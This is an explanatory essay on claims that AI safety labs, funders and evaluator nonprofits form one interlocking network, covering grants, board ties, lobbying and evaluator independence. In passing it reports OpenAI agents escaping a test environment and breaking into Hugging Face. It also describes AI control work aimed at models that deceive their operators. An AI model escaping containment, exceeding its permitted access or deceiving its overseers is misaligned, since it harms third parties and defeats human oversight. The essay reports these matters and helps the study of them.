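# The charge that AI safety is one interlocking network of labs, funders and nonprofits

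## The organisations, the funders and the kinds of ties between them

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing aims their makers never intended. Some of this work happens inside the companies that build the systems. Much of the rest happens in nonprofits, and a few very rich donors pay for a large part of it. People in the field tend to know one another. They have worked in each other's organisations and sat on each other's boards, a few have married each other, and some own shares in the companies. Critics conclude that the companies, donors and nonprofits are in effect one network, though they disagree about its purpose.

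### Four kinds of organisation

Frontier labs train the most capable AI models. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which Google owns, makes Gemini. All three also employ safety researchers, so each is partly an AI safety organisation as well as an AI company.

Research and evaluation nonprofits study AI models and their risks from outside the labs. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) tests what models can do on their own and reviews what labs say about the dangers. Redwood Research, in Berkeley, works on "AI control", which means keeping a system's behaviour safe even if it is trying to deceive the people running it. Epoch AI collects data on where the technology is heading and builds tests for it, including a mathematics benchmark made with OpenAI.

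In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), and the two groups published a joint report in August.

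These groups don't all mean the same thing by independence. METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations but also takes some from large AI companies, and its *Support us* lists Google as one of them.

Policy and advocacy groups try to change laws or public opinion. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, lobbies in Washington. Encode, which began as a youth organisation, campaigns for AI bills in state capitals and in Congress. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is a think tank that writes policy research for governments.

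That leaves the funders, which outsiders often mix up.

### Who the funders are

Roughly speaking, Good Ventures has the money but no staff, Coefficient Giving acts as its staff, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is a procedure for distributing one man's money, and Longview Philanthropy advises other wealthy donors on their giving.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that it has no employees. Staff at Coefficient Giving compare causes and pick most of its grants. Coefficient Giving began as GiveWell Labs, a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. It was then called Open Philanthropy, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

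Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Older sources use the former name, often shortened to "Open Phil". The organisation said it changed its name because it now works with many donors. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving's communications director acknowledges that for most of its history it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". The shift is real but partial. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than double that in 2025, but it also describes Good Ventures as its founding partner and plans to expand that partnership.

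The Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses its grants differently. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, and he delegates much of the choice to other people. In the 2025 round he had twelve "recommenders". For each applicant, a recommender estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding, then revised the estimates after arguing with the others. Tallinn wrote down similar numbers for how far he wanted to defer to each recommender. Software combined the two sets of numbers into a table of proposed grants, and Tallinn could still adjust the amounts at the end. Nine of the twelve recommenders agreed to let the fund publish their names.

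The Survival and Flourishing Fund published the results in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The list includes METR, all three of the policy groups above and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field. For 2026 the fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, partly to reach organisations it had not funded before.

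Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, offers tailored advice to donors who give more than $1 million a year. These donors can make the recommended grants themselves or pay into funds Longview manages. One of these, the Frontier AI Fund, made grants to 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview accepts nothing from frontier AI companies, their founders, their board members or foundations those people control. It has had financial support from another funder, Coefficient Giving, which helped pay its running costs early on.

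### Effective altruism

Most of these funders have roots in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence, and often arithmetic, to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Early causes included malaria and the treatment of farm animals. AI became a cause through "longtermism", the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. Longtermists argue that if a technology might kill everyone, preventing that is very valuable even at modest odds. Many adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, particularly on safety. Zachary Robinson, who heads the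 Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI has.

The influence of effective altruism (EA) is hard to measure because it is unclear who counts as a member. The movement has no leader, and many people share its ideas without using its name. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is an obvious example. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (AFP, carried by eNCA, 2026) describes him as a key figure of the movement's early days who now keeps his distance. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that neither he nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has ever identified as an effective altruist. A count of "EA-linked" organisations can therefore be large or small depending on whether it is based on funding, friendships, past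 statements or what people call themselves.

### From mailing lists to a stock market listing

In the early 2000s the people who worried about machines cleverer than humans were mostly hobbyists on internet mailing lists, plus a handful of philosophers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. They had very little money. Funding later came through charity evaluation. In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna describe an early conversation about iodised salt with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, as a turning point. The project that grew out of that meeting began funding AI safety in 2015, and in 2017 it reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a young nonprofit. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. ChatGPT made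 the subject famous at the end of 2022, within weeks of the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been EA's best-known donor and whom a jury later convicted of fraud. The field recovered, and Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That figure covers all giving, and nobody yet knows how much of it will go to AI safety.

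### Five kinds of tie

A tie between two organisations could carry information, so that one knows what the other is planning. It could create an interest, so that someone gains or loses depending on how the other organisation fares. It could also create loyalty, since people tend to go easy on friends and old colleagues even when they gain nothing by it. The critics' case rests on five kinds of tie, which differ a good deal in which of these three effects they have.

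Grants mostly create an interest, which is stronger for the recipient than for the funder. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient Giving helped Redwood Research get started and still funds it; the latest large grant, in November 2025, was about $36 million. Grants run out, so Redwood's managers have a reason to care what Coefficient's grantmakers think of them. The grantmakers have a weaker reason to care about Redwood, which is that they probably don't want to see an organisation fail after backing it for years. Grants also give funders some information, because applicants have to explain their plans.

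Shareholdings create a measurable financial interest. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the company, according to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, so the foundation has more to give away when OpenAI's value rises. Grantmakers can hold shares too. Coefficient Giving has promised a malaria charity future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). An owner who promises shares to charity no longer gets richer when their price rises, but still has an interest in the price because the causes the owner cares about receive more money.

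Governing roles, such as a seat on a board, can do all three things at once. Directors see the accounts, choose the chief executive and owe a duty to the organisation. When one person holds a governing role in two organisations, the tie is called an interlock, and the person's duties can conflict if the organisations' interests differ. Moskovitz, for example, co-founded Good Ventures and sits on the board of Coefficient Giving. This interlock is not odd, since a donor is helping to oversee the people who give his money away. A seat shared between a lab and its evaluator would be more questionable.

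Critics most readily bring up family and household ties. Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, left it in April 2024 and now works at Anthropic. He is married to Daniela Amodei. Couples usually share their finances, so one spouse's stock gives the other a financial interest, and spouses have an obvious loyalty to each other. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether a couple shares professional secrets, since many do and many don't.

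People who change jobs take information with them and keep loyalties to their old employers. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on AI for disease prevention, and he presumably arrived knowing a lot about how Coefficient Giving chooses grants. Berger says that the two organisations compare notes. The prospect of a future job may matter more than a past move, because a researcher who hopes to work at a lab has a reason not to annoy it. Someone who leaves a lab but keeps their shares is tied to it both as a former employee and as a shareholder.

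Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, one of the groups that investigated OpenAI, and the OpenAI Foundation hired Trefethen from Coefficient Giving. But the grant gives Redwood no stake in OpenAI's success, and Trefethen's new job gives him no say over Redwood. A diagram that draws every tie as the same kind of line will make OpenAI and Redwood look connected without showing that either has any hold over the other.

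### The words and the charges

Three terms from social science come up throughout this dispute. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share beliefs and a policy aim, and whose knowledge policymakers rely on. Groupthink is poor group judgement that occurs when members seek agreement instead of testing alternatives. Capture occurs when an overseer shifts from serving the public interest toward serving the interests of those it oversees.

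Critics make three versions of the charge against the network. The coordination charge is that a funded network manufactures alarm about AI and steers policy toward the regulation it wants. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, calls it the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The dependence charge is that safety organisations rely too heavily on AI companies and their shareholders to hold them to account. The uniformity charge is that shared training, funding and social life make people in the field think alike and exclude other views. Defenders answer all three by saying that any young specialist field has dense ties and that such ties do not prove that anything is wrong.

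The coordination charge and the dependence charge imply opposite effects on the AI industry, though people often run them together. The coordination charge is that the network hurts the industry by frightening governments into slowing it down, while the dependence charge is that the network helps the industry by giving the labs a reputation for safety they haven't earned. A critic who makes both charges has to explain how the same grants and friendships produce both effects, for instance by arguing that rules meant to slow the industry would burden the biggest labs' smaller rivals.

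## The charge that a funded network manufactures alarm to win regulation

Brendan Bordelon, a Politico reporter, published the first detailed evidence for the coordination charge in October 2023. He found that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that recruits people with technical knowledge, trains them and finds them temporary posts in government. Some of the fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, and others for congressional committees that play a large part in writing AI law. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune that week and called the influence covert.

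A fellow costs a congressional office nothing, and few offices employ anyone else who understands the technology. The fellow can brief the member, suggest hearing witnesses and comment on draft bills. The arrangement is legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets outside nonprofits cover the pay of people they lend to government. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected on ethical grounds, arguing that fellows should not work on policy in which the organisation funding them has an interest.

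Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, said that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy and then set up their own legal entity to pay the fellows. According to a somewhat hostile retelling in The New American, a John Birch Society magazine, Levine denied that Open Philanthropy had any say in screening, training or placing the fellows. That may well be true, but a young organisation with one dominant funder doesn't need instructions to know what the funder cares about. But outside groups have paid for fellows in Congress since at least 1973, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science began sending scientists there. Horizon differed mainly in how much of its money came from one donor with strong views on the subject. Bordelon documented the money and the posts, from which it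 is plausible to infer that the fellows bent policy toward the donor's wishes.

If the funded network was bending policy, it met resistance. By 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a lobbying campaign against strict AI rules, with Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch on the same side. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had said a year earlier that he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, now said he would need to know what specific harm a law was supposed to stop.

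### From fellowships to a "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, then Trump's AI and crypto czar, widened the charge in November 2025. He argued on X that Americans distrust AI because rich effective altruists have paid for a propaganda campaign against it. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces his case to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI and lists hundreds of them. She attributes much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. She puts their combined spending on existential risk from AI (the risk that it wipes out humanity) at more than $1 billion, and concludes that the movement is "top down" and not grassroots.

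The argument more or less became government policy in September 2026. Just after several heads of AI labs called for slower development, Trump dismissed their warnings as part of a "sick conspiracy". Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the outcry was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to growing competition from open-source AI, as Basu reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026).

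Later that month a memo circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that its author is a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei among the network's builders. The adviser also listed Amodei's sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, under the label "The Anthropic knot". Their marriage and Karnofsky's former job at Open Philanthropy are matters of record. As Curi and Caputo describe it, the memo contains no evidence that the family planned a campaign, and much of it concerns veganism, abortion and the moral standing of shrimp.

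Put together, the charge runs roughly like this:

1. A handful of donors with a shared philosophy pay for most of the groups that warn of an AI catastrophe.
2. These groups spread one message, and public fear of AI comes largely from it.
3. The groups coordinate, and they seize on incidents to push laws they already wanted.
4. Those laws would benefit the donors and the companies close to them.

If all of this is true, a senator might hear the same warning from a think tank, a fellow on her own staff, a worried lab employee and a frightened constituent, and take it for four independent opinions when somebody paid to have one opinion repeated.

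### Whether the money explains the fear

The shared funding is the best-documented part of the charge. Nobody disputes that a few donors pay for a large share of the field, and Open Philanthropy did not contest Weiss-Blatt's sums when Roytburg asked it for comment. It said it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of AI and also wants the benefits.

But Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure covers money to study the risk as well as money to reduce it, and Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy had funded technical research on AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. When Sacks calls the funding "propaganda money", he counts grants for laboratory research as spending on publicity.

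Sacks's evidence that the propaganda worked is that 83% of poll respondents in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. This is weak evidence, because the two countries also differ in their press, their recent economic growth and how freely people criticise official policy to a pollster, and any of these might account for some of the gap. To show that the donors caused the gap, he would need something like a comparison of Americans who had seen the funded messages with similar Americans who had not.

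Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. If donors had bought public opinion, the public would probably share the donors' fears. Much of the anger at AI still fits Adelstein's description. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mostly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. In November 2026 voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

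Adelstein's point is now dated, however. By September 2026, Forlini reports, 63% of Americans in a Politico poll thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, which is the fear the donors have spent money on. One would expect this result if the charge were true, but also if people had been reading the news, since by then OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and the heads of the leading labs were asking for a slowdown.

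The labs' leaders don't fit the idea of a single message from a single source. Curi and Caputo list Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among those who called for slower development. They run competing companies, Musk has sued OpenAI, and none of them depends on Coefficient Giving for money.

### The letter and the calendar

The most detailed case for coordination comes from the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) argues that effective altruists had planned a push for a slowdown and made use of the break-in, an open letter and the resignation of one employee, Jacob Coxon. Wang points first to the timing. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 21 July 2026. On 23 July, Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican,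 introduced an amended version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act. The open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July, signed by 1,300 employees of American AI labs by Wang's count.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, gave the letter organisational support, which is real coordination of the kind any open letter needs. Wang tries to connect the nonprofits to effective altruism and to Anthropic, but some links are stronger than others. Encode's is solid, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund pays for some of its work. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Wang adds that Longview once received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but FTX collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley joined Longview.

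The case against Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, is thinner. He once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress. He also donated to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which shares a parent network with a nonprofit that Anthropic supports. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) puts his gift at $10,000, out of the $20.7 million the committee had raised by the end of September. Such indirect links prove little, because in a small field almost anyone can be connected to almost anyone else in a few steps.

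Wang also describes the letter as a call for the government to slow AI down. The signers wanted Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, as Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, a signer who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, said that he and most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a pace that would still be faster than today's.

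Two bills in two days does look prepared, and at least one of them was, since Obernolte was amending an existing bill. Advocates and legislators commonly keep proposals ready and bring them out when an event makes people listen. Wang shows that this happened, but it doesn't follow that the alarm was artificial. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and OpenAI and its victim announced it. Lieu had been asking since 2024 for a concrete harm, and he cited this one in his press release for the bill. Wang notes that Anthropic ranks second among the sources of Lieu's campaign money and first among Obernolte's. (Companies can't give to federal candidates directly, so such rankings add up gifts from employees and company political committees.) Donations could have made both men more receptive, but they don't explain why the bills came that week.

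The next wave of alarm followed METR's 91-page report on the attack in August. Platformer describes how it spread across social media within hours and revived talk of laws to pace AI development. A critic can fairly point out that Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated, used to work at Open Philanthropy. Her background is a reason to check the report against the account from OpenAI, which had already admitted the break-in.

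### The subpoenas

OpenAI had itself looked for a hidden organiser behind its critics. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Musk, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project, a small group that tracks AI companies' promises. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the filing raised reasonable questions about who was paying for the opposition. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk did not fund it. He also said that OpenAI had demanded the group's private communications about a California AI safety bill, which had little to do with Musk, and called the subpoena an attempt at intimidation.

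A subpoena is one of the few tools that could produce documentary evidence of coordination, so OpenAI's suspicion deserved a fair hearing in court. But OpenAI suspected Musk, while Sacks puts Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried at the centre of the network and the White House memo puts the Amodeis there. A network can have several patrons, but if its central direction were as plain as the accusers say, they would probably agree on who was directing it.

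### Who would gain

Trump has asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gave Bordelon an answer in 2023. She thought Open Philanthropy's concerns led toward a licensing system, in which companies would need government permission to build advanced AI. Licences would entrench the few rich companies that could meet the requirements. Altman asked senators for a licensing agency that same year, which gave her worry some support.

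This is the most plausible part of the charge, and it depends on what the rules contain. Anthropic (2026) wants developers of models that pose a catastrophic risk to be required to test them, publish the results, submit to independent evaluation and keep the models secure. Governments could fine companies and, ultimately, block dangerous models. These rules would apply to Anthropic and its biggest competitors, and would have little effect on a startup building an ordinary chatbot. They would be harder on a startup trying to catch up with the frontier, since an incumbent can spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue.

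Anthropic also wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both measures have a national security rationale and would also protect Anthropic's revenue from Chinese competitors, which gives Sacks's suspicion about open-source competition some support. Public evidence supports the claim that some of the rules would benefit Anthropic financially, but it does not show that Anthropic wants them for that reason. Nobody has yet produced internal documents that would settle the question.

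### Political money on both sides

Two well-funded political networks are now fighting over AI regulation, each built around super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

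Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started later and has less money. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave that arm $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. On these figures, the company had supplied at most a quarter of the money by the end of June and about two-fifths after its second gift, although Wang calls the group "primarily funded by Anthropic". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also donated $1 million, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic executives and employees supplied much of the $3.4 million that one of the network's super PACs raised in the second quarter.

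Anthropic says that Public First Action cannot use the company's donations to influence elections. Transformer's tracker shows Public First Action sending about $15.4 million to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm. The group had enough money from other donors to cover this, but the restriction still has less effect than it seems to, because every dollar that Anthropic gives for public education frees another donor's dollar for campaigning.

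Together the two camps spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tally that Stan cites. Much of it was spent for or against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to an opponent who also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was.

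Part of the coordination charge is true. People with money, including a frontier lab and its staff, openly fund an organised campaign for the AI rules they prefer. That does not show that they manufacture alarm, and the Bores race is slight evidence against that claim, because the safety side outspent its opponents nearly two to one there and its candidate still lost. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, instead counts Anthropic and OpenAI as members of the same industry. It says AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms.

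### The accusers' own campaign

The people who make the charge also have interests and an organisation. Sacks is a venture capitalist. In September 2026 the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", which *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes as part of an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reports that Sacks has also endorsed the Innovation Council, a group that plans to spend $100 million on candidates who back Trump's AI agenda. This doesn't make the charge false, but Sacks is describing the other side's publicity as a plot while helping to promote his own side's.

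Each side accuses the other of astroturfing, which means passing off a paid campaign as a popular one. Humans First, a group that appeals to Trump's supporters, got more than 60 of his loyalists, including Steve Bannon, to sign a letter asking that the most powerful models require government approval before release. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a role in the group's origins and that some of Trump's allies suspect it is a front. The suspicion is reasonable about the organisers but explains less about Bannon, who has his own following and whose dislike of Silicon Valley doesn't depend on their money. On the industry side, The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that opposes the big technology companies, says in its statement *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) that Leading the Future's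 nonprofit arm, Build American AI, paid for influencer advertisements on TikTok and Instagram without proper disclosure.

Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* uses much the same method as Wang to map personal connections in the industry's campaign. It follows former employees of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, through the groups that now oppose AI laws. Transformer is itself part of the network that the other side describes, since its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has taken money from AI safety donors. If shared employers and donors proved that the alarm about AI is manufactured, they would also prove that the opposition to AI laws is manufactured.

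## The charge that the watchdogs depend on the companies they watch

Most people who make the dependence charge think AI is more dangerous than the labs admit. Some want development stopped, and some write from inside effective altruism. They worry that the groups meant to check the labs are too entangled with them to do so. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists have become too cosy with the industry and too willing to let AI inherit the future. Williams wants humanists to lead instead.

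Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. These ties matter to the dependence charge mainly because they connect the evaluators to the labs.

### How the money goes round

The March 2026 essay "EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose" contains the fullest version of the argument. Moloch is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for a bad outcome that people produce together although none of them wants it. A later article, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, builds on the essay.

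Effective altruists decided that AI safety was among the world's most important problems, and many of them went to work at AI companies. Some of those companies, Anthropic above all, became enormously valuable. Employees who held shares grew rich, and many of them want to give money away. They tend to take advice from people they trust, often other effective altruists, who recommend AI safety groups. Some of those groups test Anthropic's models or propose rules for the company, so their funding depends on how well Anthropic does.

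Part of this was still a forecast in March. Anthropic has since gone public, and it now employs many new billionaires and multimillionaires who are effective altruists or at least curious about effective altruism, according to Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*.

The last step is the important one, and it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic has a million dollars to give and two proposals to consider. One group wants to build better tests, which Anthropic could use in its own safety policy. The other wants a law that would halt Anthropic's training runs. The engineer presumably thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, or would work somewhere else, and so sincerely prefers the tests. If a few thousand colleagues reason the same way, only the first group hires. After some years, most people in AI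 safety are doing work that the labs find acceptable, although nobody has pressured them. This is a selection effect: the views expressed in a field change because of who gets hired or funded, without anyone changing their mind.

The essay sets a low bar for capture. It counts a watchdog as captured once its funding makes it less able to reach findings that would hurt the funder, even if it currently has no such findings to report. On this view, it is a problem for a drug company to pay the institute that tests its drugs, even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest. That seems right as a principle for designing institutions, but it also makes the charge hard to refute, because outsiders can't easily observe an ability that a watchdog has had no occasion to use.

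Jacob Davis makes a harsher argument in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). He thinks the movement now mostly maintains an insular subculture around the tech industry, and that AI safety funding is a way to spread money among its members. He also argues that much technical safety work makes AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. The technique was supposed to help make models behave, but Davis says it has improved performance far more than safety. If he is right, a donor with shares in a lab can profit from safety research that outsiders do for free.

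Davis is less convincing when he argues that AI safety is no longer short of money because Anthropic, which he calls a leading AI safety organisation, is worth about $1.5 trillion. Investors paid that price for a business that sells Claude, and very little of the money funds checks on the product by anyone outside the company.

### Money

Labs sometimes pay their evaluators directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the lab, and that Anthropic said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is big enough that losing the fee would hardly affect it. Small nonprofits are more vulnerable to a loss of funding, even when their money comes from charity. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood Research's reported revenue fell almost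 to nothing between 2023 and 2024, and it kept going by drawing on its assets.

METR has gone further than most to keep the labs' money out. It used to accept donations from lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half its funding. Elizabeth Barnes listed these gifts among METR's "conflicting incentives" in *Quick takes*, a post about its fundraising. METR has since stopped taking them. It now names the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, among its donors, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Several of these funders have no obvious stake in whether Anthropic or OpenAI prospers.

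Financial ties can push an evaluator toward harshness as well as leniency. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a startup that studies how AI models work internally, would be one of its embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the stake, one of Goodfire's owners gains when OpenAI looks bad. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) uses the case to criticise a standard that several evaluators have adopted, because it requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but does not clearly bar a competitor from controlling them. He adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

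### Access

Even if METR raised ten times as much money, all of it from foundations with no connection to AI, it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model. Only the lab has the model, and METR has acknowledged that companies have no legal duty to give outside testers the access they need. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* concludes that financial independence "shifted the problem rather than solving it".

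The terms of access have improved a lot. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warns readers not to think METR "audited" GPT-4 or Claude in its early work with the labs. METR did that work under nondisclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot in which METR examined their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out before they answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

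Anthropic then began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR is to publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The last condition is awkward for METR, which takes no money from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free model time from them. Barnes wrote that several labs also provide it for research unconnected with any particular evaluation. METR could presumably pay to use released models, but it needs permission to use unreleased ones.

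*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison fails here because a bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their report.

METR's managers know that there will be another evaluation and would like to be invited, so Anthropic could influence them without making a threat. Expelling METR after a critical report would hurt Anthropic, because it promised this arrangement in public and everyone would assume the criticism was right. The bigger danger is that a lab could offer a shorter visit or fewer documents next time, and few outsiders would know. A little-known evaluator might lose its access altogether without anyone noticing. Of the three forms of dependence,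 dependence on access has the best support, because it follows from who owns the models and doesn't require guessing at donors' motives.

Some critics think that evaluation on these terms does harm even when it is honest. An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, objects that evaluators put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because they look for evidence that a model is dangerous and the company carries on unless they find it. The adviser argues that if leading experts think a research programme might cause human extinction, the company should have to prove that it won't. Even a clean result proves little about safety. Britain's AI Security Institute has stated that its tests are not comprehensive and do not aim to declare any system safe.

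The adviser also thinks that evaluations are of little use until a law forces someone to act on them, and that they draw people away from campaigning for such laws. Opponents reply that the European Union, California and New York already have AI laws, and that legislators will find it easier to require testing if competent testers are already at work. This is a good answer on whether evaluators are useful, but it doesn't address whether they are independent. If a law required outside tests but let each lab choose its tester, evaluators would still need the labs' goodwill.

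### The next job

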